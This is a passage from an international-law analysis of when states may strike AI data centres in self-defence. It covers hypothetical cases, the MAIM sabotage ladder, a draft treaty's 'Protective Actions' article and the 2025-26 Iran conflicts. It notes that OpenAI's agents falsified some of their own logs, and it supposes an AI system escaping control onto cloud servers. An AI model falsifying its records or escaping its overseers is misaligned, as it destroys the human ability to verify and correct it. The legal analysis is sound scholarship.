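If the hospitals cannot hold out until the shutdown, State A is willing to stop the system but unable to do so in time. State B is then in a similar position to when nobody answered, except that State A has told it exactly how long the shutdown will take, which is better evidence of inability than silence. Under the unwilling or unable doctrine, a government that answers honestly could therefore be easier to attack lawfully than one that does not reply. That result is hard to defend. Terranova's proposal that the defender should have to show it can do better than the host state would reduce the problem, because State B would have to prove that a strike would protect the patients sooner than State A's engineers could.

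### A model still in training

A company in State A is training an AI model. Experts expect the finished model to be able to cause mass deaths, but neither the company nor anyone else plans to attack State B.

No armed attack is expected here, so there is no attacker and nothing that could be imminent. The closest published opinion supports this view. Writing in 2024 in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could treat China's development of AI as an imminent armed attack, and thought this "extremely unlikely". They were discussing a rival government, which could decide to attack someone. The argument for striking a company with no such plan is weaker. AI models have become much more capable since then, but a more dangerous capability does not by itself make an attack imminent.

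State B's window to act may well be closing. Training a large model ties up thousands of specialised chips, often in one place. Once training ends, the company can copy the weights to other countries within hours, and a strike that would have worked during training may then be useless. But as with the Osirak reactor, a closing window does not by itself satisfy the last window test, because the company is not committed to attacking anyone.

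A strike might not stop the company. Developers save copies of the unfinished weights during training so that they can resume after a fault. Unless State B also destroyed those copies, the strike might only delay the model until the company found more chips.

Bethlehem's factors leave the most room for abuse, unless a government must first be highly confident that someone is going to attack.

State B also has months to act peacefully. It can restrict chip exports, press State A to regulate the company, or take the matter to the Security Council.

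### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that a strike would work and that no copies run elsewhere. In the first two cases, it also assumes that the expected harm is grave enough and that only force would protect the grid and the hospitals. In the third, it assumes that disconnecting the grid and the hospitals would protect them until State A has finished.

| Case | Restrictive view | Caroline standard | Last window of opportunity | Bethlehem principles |
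|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A's army orders an attack on the grid tonight | No, unless the AI system has begun to carry out the order | Yes: the attack is hours away and no other means will work | Yes, once further delay would make a strike useless | Probably yes: the attack is near, likely and grave, but the principles concern non-state actors |
| A system escapes and the host state is silent | No: the attack has not begun | Doubtful: an hour is short enough, but it is unclear whose attack this is | Doubtful: the window is closing, but only the machine's own plan shows commitment | Arguable: speed and scale favour force and may excuse the lack of consent, but no person intends an attack |
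| The host state asks for six hours | No: the attack has not begun | No: State B has a choice of means | No: State B can still protect itself while it waits | No: the host state is acting and State B has other effective means |
| A company trains a dangerous model | No: there is no attack | No: there is time for other means | No: nobody is committed to attacking | No, if State B must be confident that an attack is coming; a looser reading might allow it |

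The restrictive view differs most from the other tests in the case of the army's order. In the case of the escaped system, the main doubt is who the attacker is, and that doubt would remain even if the attack were faster.

Fairly small changes in the facts would reverse several of these verdicts:

- The army's order turns out to be a plan for use only if war breaks out. State A is not committed to attacking, so State B may not strike under any of the tests.
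- State A's government learns what the escaped system is doing and publicly declares that it should continue. The attack may then become State A's own, which removes the doubt about the attacker.
- The cloud company suspends the escaped system's account, and no other copies are running. Force is no longer necessary, even if State A never answers.
- After six hours State A has made no progress and asks for six more, and the hospitals can't run on manual controls any longer. State B can now argue that State A is unable to stop the system, though it still has to show whose attack it is.
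- The company hands its finished model to State A's army, which orders it to black out State B's grid tonight. The case is then the same as the first one.

### What to show the Security Council

Article 51 requires a report to the Security Council but does not say what evidence it should contain. The defender makes the first assessment itself. Afterwards, as O’Meara notes, a court or, more often, other states and international organisations judge it objectively. No rule prescribes a list of evidence for a strike on a data centre, but the tests imply that State B should be able to produce:

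- an estimate by engineers and doctors of how long the outage would have lasted and how many people it would have killed;
- the order, or other proof that State A was responsible, or an explanation of why self-defence applies to an attack by a non-state actor;
- dated records of the plan and of the first steps to carry it out, with the time at which State B learned of each;
- a log of its calls to the host state, the developer and the cloud company, and the reasons why disconnecting its own systems would not have been enough;
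- network data showing that the system was running in the building it hit, and what it knew and did about copies elsewhere;
- an account of the damage to other users of the data centre and of any deaths among the staff.

State B should not rely on the AI system's own logs alone, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. Records from the cloud company, the network operators and the hospitals would be harder to falsify all at once. But private companies own much of this evidence, and participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe noted that the US government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI system's behaviour. A government that has not arranged access to those records beforehand is unlikely to get it within an hour. The participants also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or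 a rogue AI system, so misidentifying the attacker could lead a government to strike the wrong country.

State B may also want to hide how it obtained the army's order. It could show the document privately to members of the Council, or let independent engineers examine the technical records.

A missile strike can destroy the best evidence along with the servers. Investigators would lose the logs and the model, which they could have tested to see whether it would have attacked. State B should therefore copy what it can before it fires. If it can instead isolate the computers and leave them intact, outsiders can check later whether the danger was real.

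## Proposals for sabotage and strikes against AI projects

On almost any reading of the imminence tests, a state may not bomb a data centre just because a company there is training a dangerous model. Two proposals published in 2025 nevertheless envisage attacks on AI projects before anyone has used them to do harm. One is a theory of deterrence between great powers, the other an article in a draft treaty. Both are meant to stop states from racing to build *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

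### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no nuclear power dares attack another because the victim would destroy it in return.

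They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whatever happens. If it loses control of its system, everyone is at risk. If it keeps control, it may invent weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear forces. The rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. The paper describes a ladder of measures:

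- spying on the developers and their data centres;
- covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants;
- physical strikes on data centres or power plants;
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because the other methods would work. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. A huge data centre could take three to five times as long to build underground as an ordinary one, and building it there would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

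The paper places a "kinetic threshold" just below physical strikes, but the legal threshold for a use of force is lower. Spying is not a use of force, and corrupting a training run probably isn't either. But a cyberattack that wrecks a power plant is a use of force, and covert sabotage could be too if it ruined enough chips.

The Charter also bans threats of force, on which deterrence depends. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before any attack, whereas a nuclear power that threatens to retaliate is at least threatening to respond to one. If self-defence would not justify the strike, the threat breaches the Charter even if deterrence succeeds and no strike takes place.

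### Prediction or advice

In an FAQ, Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists analysed mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects, and they favour agreements not to fortify data centres. Even if they hope that nobody will carry out sabotage, they are recommending that states prepare for it and remain vulnerable to it.

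Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the two claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates them and estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. He takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence: 70 per cent.
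- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months: 60 per cent.
- If so, the United States backs down: 60 per cent.

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that the deterrent works only if several conditions all hold.

A forecast that states will attack AI projects may be correct even if every such attack is unlawful. Showing that the attacks would be lawful requires arguing that they are self-defence.

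### A lead in AI is not an armed attack

Researchers at RAND criticised threats of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They add that its bid for dominance could count as an act of war.

Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack, not an "act of war", and a state does not attack anyone by developing a technology, even one that will overturn the balance of power. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, could not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully and would see an imminent threat to its existence. Russia might well react that way, but its fear would rest on what the United States could do, without evidence that it had decided to do it. The Security Council condemned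 Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, which Israel had justified by a similar fear.

The original paper accurately uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", and its historical examples are also preventive. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither idea became policy, so they are not evidence of what states accept as lawful.

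Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. But the countries most likely to be targets would be reluctant to accept a rule that lets each power sabotage whatever it considers a threat.

State B would have a better case for sabotage if it obtained a copy of an order by State A's leaders to destroy State B's nuclear missiles with their new system as soon as it is ready next month. State B could then point to a planned attack and a committed attacker, and a supporter of the last window of opportunity test might let it act before the system is finished. MAIM, however, predicts sabotage whenever any rival believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk, even without such an order. If the feared risk is that State A will lose control of its system, there may be no attacker.

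### Red lines and poor visibility

Most critics of MAIM question whether it would work, but some of their objections also bear on imminence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is a single, visible event, while a state can improve its AI in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. Its rivals may miss the progress or misjudge how dangerous the system is.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its essay *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model's abilities can also grow after training, as people find better ways to use it. A foreign intelligence service knows less than the developers, so it would struggle to show a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that a project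 is about to become dangerous, let alone that someone is about to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "intelligence recursion" is a usable red line. They define it as AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves, so that each generation builds the next. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which gives rivals time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it must be, and no state seems eager to test the threshold.

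These are reasonable answers about deterrence, but they weaken the legal case. If rivals have months or years, they have time to negotiate or go to the Security Council, and it is hard to show that only force will work. Ambiguity also lets the state that feels threatened decide, after the event, where the line was. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states can use early acts of sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. If such an act amounts to force, it looks more like an armed reprisal than self-defence, since its purpose is to send a message.

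Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for instance at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could monitor these activities more easily, which would make the deterrent more practical. But an earlier line is also further from any possible attack, which weakens a claim of self-defence.

He also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A delay could still be useful if it left time to reach an agreement. But if better security made cyberattacks ineffective, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

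### Article XII of the draft treaty

The other proposal would put attacks on AI projects under common rules. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban AI training above a set scale and put large clusters of AI chips under international inspection. The drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law" and that experts would need to rework the text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a version of the treaty that keeps the draft's article on the use of force almost unchanged.

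Article XII says that states have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. A party may take "Protective Actions" against another party or a state outside the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

To act, a party needs credible evidence that someone is carrying out, or "imminently intends to conduct", forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence. "Imminently" therefore applies to training a model, not to an attack. The aim is easy to prove because the draft assumes that any unauthorised development above the training limits is meant to produce superintelligence.

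The limit for a training run is 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. A government about to repeat that training without permission would meet the draft's condition for a strike. A plan to exceed the limit may be a sensible reason for an inspection, but it is not evidence of an armed attack, so the reference to Article 51 does not make the strike self-defence.

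The treaty allows force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government, and it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The treaty's Executive Council then reviews the action and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified. By contrast, Article 51 requires only a report to the Security Council, and covert sabotage under MAIM might never be reported. Scher and colleagues say they included the right to use force partly so that they could limit it.

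A single party decides whether to strike, and the review comes afterwards. The exception for urgent cases could cover most of the important ones, since the drafters expect AI to advance quickly. In the November version, the Executive Council begins with only two members, the United States and China, so each would help to judge its own strikes.

### Consent given in advance

Between parties to the treaty, consent is a better legal basis for Article XII than self-defence. The usual reasoning, set out in Corten's *Intervention by Invitation*, is that Article 2(4) bans force by one state against another, so an operation the territorial state has agreed to falls outside the ban. The typical case is a government that asks for foreign troops to help fight rebels. A party that discovered an illegal training run on its territory and could not stop it might likewise welcome a foreign operation.

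Consent in a treaty is more doubtful, because a government gives it years before anyone knows when, where or against whom force will be used. Two earlier treaties are partial precedents. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if the assembly of member governments decides to. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to restore the agreed order in Cyprus. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, and the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. Article XII resembles the Cyprus treaty more closely, because it also lets one state act alone.

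The difficult case is a party that is running the forbidden project itself and objects to the strike. If its objection cancels its earlier consent, Article XII gives the others no right to strike when they most want one. If the objection has no effect, the state has signed away part of its protection from force. The draft also leaves a state open to Protective Actions after it withdraws on twelve months' notice. That state's consent has ended by then, so the other parties would need a different justification.

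Consent that a state cannot withdraw may also conflict with a *peremptory norm*, a rule so fundamental that states may not agree to set it aside. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm at the time states conclude it. Lawyers disagree about how much of the ban on force has this status. The International Law Commission (2022) lists the prohibition of aggression, which is narrower than the full ban. The Oxford thesis *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm* argues that lawful self-defence and force authorised under the Charter fall outside the peremptory norm.

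Article XII would be valid if it allowed only lawful self-defence, but it would then add no new right to use force. If it allowed parties to bomb an objecting state that had attacked nobody, the whole treaty might be void, because the Vienna Convention does not let states save such a treaty by removing the offending clause. The limits on training and the inspections could then lose their legal force too. A court would probably try to avoid this by reading Article XII narrowly. The drafters could avoid the risk by putting the article in a separate agreement, and they already expect to divide the work among several treaties.

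### States outside the treaty

The parties to a treaty can promise one another not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but the treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it. If they bomb such a state's data centre, that state can still complain to the Security Council and, if the strike is grave enough, act in self-defence.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under any other agreement. A party therefore could not excuse an unlawful strike on a non-party by citing Article XII. Nor could it excuse helping with such a strike by citing the draft's first article, which requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-party states. Article 103 does not void the other agreement, and it matters less between parties, because valid consent would leave no conflict to resolve.

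The drafters hope that nearly every state will join, which would reduce the problem. But under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening force in breach of the UN Charter. If the coalition used the threat of air strikes to recruit members, a government that joined out of fear could later deny that it had validly consented.

The Security Council could lawfully authorise force against non-parties by declaring their unauthorised training a threat to the peace, without finding that any attack was imminent. Scher and colleagues cite this power as a precedent for Article XII, but individual states do not have it. The United States and China, which would lead the proposed coalition, hold two of the five vetoes, so they would still need Britain, France and Russia not to veto the decision.

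### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's centrifuges, and Scher and colleagues list Stuxnet among the precedents for Article XII. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together, and Iran did not respond with open force, so Stuxnet is a fair example of what saboteurs can do without starting a war.

Stuxnet is poor evidence of what the law allows, because neither the United States nor Israel publicly took responsibility or offered a legal defence. Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought the damage was serious enough to make it an armed attack, unless anticipatory self-defence justified it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage may deter, but a state that relies on self-defence has to report its action to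 the Security Council, which it cannot do while denying involvement.

Stuxnet does not show that sabotage can end a programme. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are a more recent example of force against the kind of building targeted in both proposals. They began on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran started firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. According to Lawfare, Iran said it struck the centres because the American military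 used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

It is unknown whether any military was using the data centres that were hit. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, finds no public evidence of such use. The article covers only the law on how to fight a war, not whether Iran had a right to use force against the two host states.

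In *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, the Security Council called Iran's operations "deplorable armed attacks" and affirmed the right of self-defence against them. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported that thirteen members voted in favour while China and Russia abstained, objecting that the text ignored the American and Israeli strikes. According to a United Nations summary of a later Council meeting, Iran described its measures as defensive and aimed at American military assets, and Russia supported Iran's right to self-defence.

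The resolution suggests that a host state may call a strike on its data centre an armed attack and respond, even if the attacking government considers the strike a limited technical measure. But the Council was condemning a campaign that also hit airports and other civilian sites, and it did not say that a single strike on a data centre would amount to an armed attack.

The strikes also do not support a right to attack AI projects in advance. Iran was already at war and said it was hitting computers that its enemy was using at the time, not stopping a model that might become dangerous later. The same is true of the at least two data centres in Tehran that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed. According to SMEX, one of them was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. These cases suggest that data centres have become ordinary targets once a war has begun. The Intercept (2026)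 reported that on 11 March an Iranian news agency listed dozens more in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including sites owned by Microsoft and Google.

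## The argument that a wide reading of imminence weakens the ban on force

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and called the attack self-defence, starting the war in which Iran bombed Amazon's data centres. Israel had also claimed self-defence for a shorter campaign in June 2025. After that campaign, a group of international lawyers published a petition on the German blog Völkerrechtsblog, saying they were gravely concerned about the erosion of the rules on the use of force. Some of Bethlehem's critics had raised related objections in 2013.

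The argument behind this concern runs as follows:

- Under a wide test, imminence depends on what the adversary intends and what chances the defender will have later. The state that wants to use force judges both.
- That state usually keeps its evidence secret, so others cannot tell a sound judgement from a mistaken or dishonest one.
- The law is the same for everyone, so whatever one government may do on this basis, any other may do too.
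- A government can describe almost any fast digital threat as its last chance to act.
- The exception therefore grows until the ban on force restrains very little.

A loose test of imminence makes abuse easier, but it weakens the ban on force only if governments abuse it and other states let them. If enough states accept the resulting claims as lawful, the law changes. If they reject the claims but do nothing, the law stays the same but governments have less reason to obey it. The attacks on Iran are the best recent evidence, because both attackers put their legal reasons in writing and dozens of governments had to react.

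### Israel's last window in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa’ar, 2025), Israel's ambassador and foreign minister described Israel's operation to the Security Council as "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". They cited "reliable intelligence" that Iran had sped up secret work on a bomb, and an Iranian plan to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years.

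Under Schmitt's test, the defender must be about to lose its last chance to stop an armed attack. The letter uses the test's name for Israel's last chance to stop Iran from getting a weapon, which is a separate question from whether Iran would have used it. According to a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, to meet the test Israel would have had to show that Iran's leaders were irrevocably committed to a nuclear attack once they had the means, and that there would be no later chance and no peaceful way to stop them. The commentary finds no concrete evidence of such a commitment.

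Israel's evidence of intent was mostly statements by Iranian leaders, including Ayatollah Ali Khamenei's recent declaration that Israel "must be eradicated and it will be". Decades of threats to destroy Israel deserve more weight than ordinary hostility, particularly since Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at it the year before. But the threats alone do not show that Iran had decided to attack with a weapon it did not yet have. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic called the Israeli operation "almost certainly illegal", as Middle East Eye reported, while the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends it as a lawful response to an imminent attack.

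Israel also made an argument that did not depend on imminence. Danon and Sa'ar described an "ongoing armed conflict" that included Iran's missile attacks of April and October 2024 and attacks by groups Iran arms. The United States joined the conflict on Israel's behalf. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) invokes collective self-defence. It also cites "vital United States interests" in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme, but such interests are not a ground for force under Article 51.

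### The American case in 2026

The campaign that began in February 2026 was much larger and killed Khamenei at the outset. The American explanation for it changed several times in under eight weeks:

- On 28 February, President Trump said the aim was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", according to Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026).
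- In early March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the threat had been imminent because Israel was about to strike Iran, and Iran would then have hit American bases. Eliav Lieblich discusses this claim in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). Rubio soon backed away from it.
- On 10 March, the United States reported to the Security Council. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) relies on American self-defence, on the collective self-defence of Israel and on an "ongoing international armed conflict". It adds that any analysis of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian misconduct, beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.
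- On 21 April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a fuller defence. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) says that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

Rubinstein relied on the continuing conflict instead. He argued that Iran and its allies had attacked Americans and Israelis for years, so an armed conflict existed by June 2025 at the latest. Such a conflict lasts until military operations have generally ended and are unlikely to resume, and he regarded the June 2025 ceasefire as only a pause for talks. While the conflict lasts, a state need not show before each new operation that another attack is imminent. Rubinstein took this rule from Brian Egan's 2016 speech, which was about campaigns against armed groups, and said it applies equally to states. He went further than Egan by writing that a state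 in a continuing conflict need not reassess necessity or proportionality either.

Brian Finucane, who once helped draft such reports for the American government, answers Rubinstein in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026). He mainly objects that Rubinstein confuses the law on how to fight with the law on when a state may start fighting. An armed conflict can legally exist once one army captures a single enemy soldier, because the definition is meant to protect people like that soldier. The existence of an armed conflict does not determine who was entitled to use force. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, yet hardly anyone would say that this made Russia's full invasion in 2022 lawful.

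The facts also do not fit the theory well. Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but Trump had announced the war's "Official END" in June 2025, and the State Department later listed it among the wars he had ended. The memorandum identifies no Iranian attack on either country in the eight months between the campaigns. Finucane adds that Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 came after Israeli strikes on Iranian officials in Damascus and on other targets, so who attacked whom is disputed.

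Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie defended the theory in a piece on the 2025 campaign for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, arguing that a state already at war does not have to wait until "the next attack" is imminent. That is sensible during the fighting, and a ceasefire should not let an attacker rearm in safety. But after eight quiet months, the claim depends on a prediction that Iran would attack again, and a government making that prediction has to answer the same questions about intention and timing that the imminence requirement was meant to raise.

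This matters to the argument about erosion because the United States ultimately justified the war under a different exception, one that does not require imminence, rather than by stretching the meaning of imminence. A stricter definition of imminence would not have ruled out that justification.

### Who can check the claim?

Supporters of a wide test can reply that, on every reading of Article 51, the defender first judges whether force is justified and other states review that decision later. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, notes that legality then depends on the facts as well as the justification offered.

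That reply is correct but incomplete, because under a wide test the reviewers must judge an enemy's intentions, often on evidence that only the defender holds.

In 2026 the evidence about the threat from Iran was less secret than the erosion argument assumes. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Finucane reports that members of Congress who had received intelligence briefings said there was no evidence of an imminent threat. The head of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators said talks with Iran were due to continue the following week. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) puts Iran five to ten years away from the intercontinental missiles Trump had warned about.

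Enough was public for outsiders to assess the strikes, and most of those who published an assessment found them unlawful. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that there was no imminent Iranian attack "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence". Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) calls the strikes a clear violation of the Charter. The Institute of International Law (2026), an association of senior jurists, repeated its 2007 position that preventive self-defence has no legal basis unless an attack is actual or "manifestly imminent". None of these assessments depends on the restrictive view, since all of them accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a state may respond to an imminent attack.

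Charles Dunlap, a retired American air force general who runs Duke University's Lawfire blog, reads the evidence differently in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He accepts the continuing-conflict theory but also argues that Iran posed an imminent threat. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it could have enriched to weapons grade within days. It then expelled the inspectors, and nobody outside Iran knew for certain where the uranium was. Dunlap applies Bethlehem's factors and concludes that the scale of a nuclear attack "very much supports" a finding of imminence.

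His case shows how strong evidence on one factor can make up for weak evidence on the others. The uranium is good evidence of what Iran might soon have been able to do, but it does not show that Iran had decided to attack. On the last window of opportunity, Dunlap quotes Rubio's estimate that Iran would have enough missiles and drones to cross a "line of immunity" in a year or a year and a half. If that was right, the United States had about a year left, and that window had not yet arrived.

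Schmitt had been open to the view that Israel's 2025 operation was lawful, but shortly before the 2026 war he and two colleagues wrote that no such justification existed this time. His test, too, can therefore rule out force even against a hostile state with enriched uranium, which counts against the claim that wide tests permit everything.

However, the evidence on Iran was unusually good. Inspectors had followed its nuclear programme for decades, satellites could photograph its sites, and mediators were talking to both sides. No comparable body inspects AI systems, and a government that says it has found an attack plan on a foreign server may be the only one to see that plan.

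### Giving Iran the same test

It is easier to judge whether a rule is tolerable when an unfriendly state uses it. In mid-February 2026, Iran faced the United States, which had bombed it eight months earlier, had been moving forces into the region for weeks, and was openly threatening to attack. Iran's missiles were vulnerable to a first strike. An Iranian lawyer could have argued that the United States was able and committed to attack, and that Iran's last chance to defend itself effectively was passing.

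Under the continuing-conflict theory, the lawyer would not have needed even that argument, because if the June 2025 war had not ended for the United States, it had not ended for Iran either. An Iranian missile attack on American bases on 20 February would then have been easier to justify as anticipatory self-defence than the American attack on 28 February, because an attack on Iran really was coming.

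Rubinstein could answer that Iran was the original aggressor, and that an aggressor has no right to defend itself against lawful self-defence. That principle is right, but each side has its own account of who started the conflict, and a test that depends on decades of history lets each side treat the other as the original aggressor.

In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton argue that the two attackers, the United States and Israel, were exempting themselves rather than offering a rule for everyone, because they named no doctrine that they would let other states use against them. This partly answers the fear that every state will gain the same licence, since an exemption for two countries cannot become a general custom. Even so, a government that sees powerful states ignore a rule has less reason to rely on it for its own safety, and Finucane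 expects more countries to seek nuclear weapons as a result.

### How other governments reacted

When the Security Council condemned the Osirak bombing in 1981, the United States criticised Israel for failing to exhaust peaceful means and, as Finucane recalls, also said that the capacity to destroy another state is not in itself "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". In 2026 the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any condemnation, so the Council's failure to condemn the strikes is weak evidence of what the law permits, and the statements of individual governments are a better guide.

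America's closest allies mostly avoided the legal question. Hamilton collected their first statements in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had not taken part, but did not say whether the strikes were lawful. Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Australia's position is odd because it supported a preventive aim without giving a legal ground for it, although its own version of the last window test rules out preventive force.

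In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe the later reactions. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with the norms, yet called it justified for global security. Spain was the first EU country to speak strongly against the operation. Italy then also rejected its legality, and France criticised it while blaming Iran for the wider escalation.

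Outside the West, more governments objected. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. At the Council's emergency meeting, Pakistan condemned "unwarranted attacks" and Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of the rules, according to the United Nations' summary, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Some of these governments have been inconsistent about the use of force. Shany and Cohen point out that several had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it happened.

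Silence can count as acceptance in customary law, but the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions require that it continue over time and that the circumstances call for a reaction. A supporter of a wide reading might treat the allies' silence as acceptance, which goes further than Tsagourias, who says only that other states' silence should not count against the last window test. But the allies did react, and several worded their reactions to avoid the legal question. Calling an operation unlawful but justified, as a minister did, or saying that the legal classification hardly matters, as a chancellor did, does not help to make the operation lawful.

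The American memorandum further weakens the 2026 war as a precedent. If the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence", other governments can hardly cite its conduct as practice supporting a wider reading of imminence. Israel's letter of June 2025 is a better precedent for the wider reading, though very few states have endorsed its reasoning.

States have mostly rejected the wide reading of imminence as law, but they have tolerated its use politically. The text of the rule has changed little since 2024. The erosion argument is right to the extent that there is now a weaker expectation that a powerful state will lose its allies' support if it breaks the rule.

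### Would governments obey a looser rule?

Shany and Cohen argue that a strict reading can also weaken the ban. They think the 2026 war probably failed the legal test, but they blame the law itself for part of the damage. Iran had called for Israel's destruction for decades and armed groups around Israel's borders, and the Security Council did little about it. The law still required Israel to wait until an attack that might destroy it had begun or was imminent. If the law cannot protect states from such threats, they warn, states with the power to act will act anyway, and respect for the whole system will decline. They suggest that lawyers should have read self-defence more flexibly because the Council was so often paralysed, but courts and scholars mostly became stricter.

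The point matters because a ban survives only if governments think they can accept it. Rubinstein argued similarly in a footnote that self-defence cannot require a state to wait until a hostile regime has a nuclear missile ready to launch. But a good deal of time passes between a regime's first interest in a bomb and its having a missile ready. A government could wait for proof that the regime had decided to attack without waiting until the launch was about to happen.

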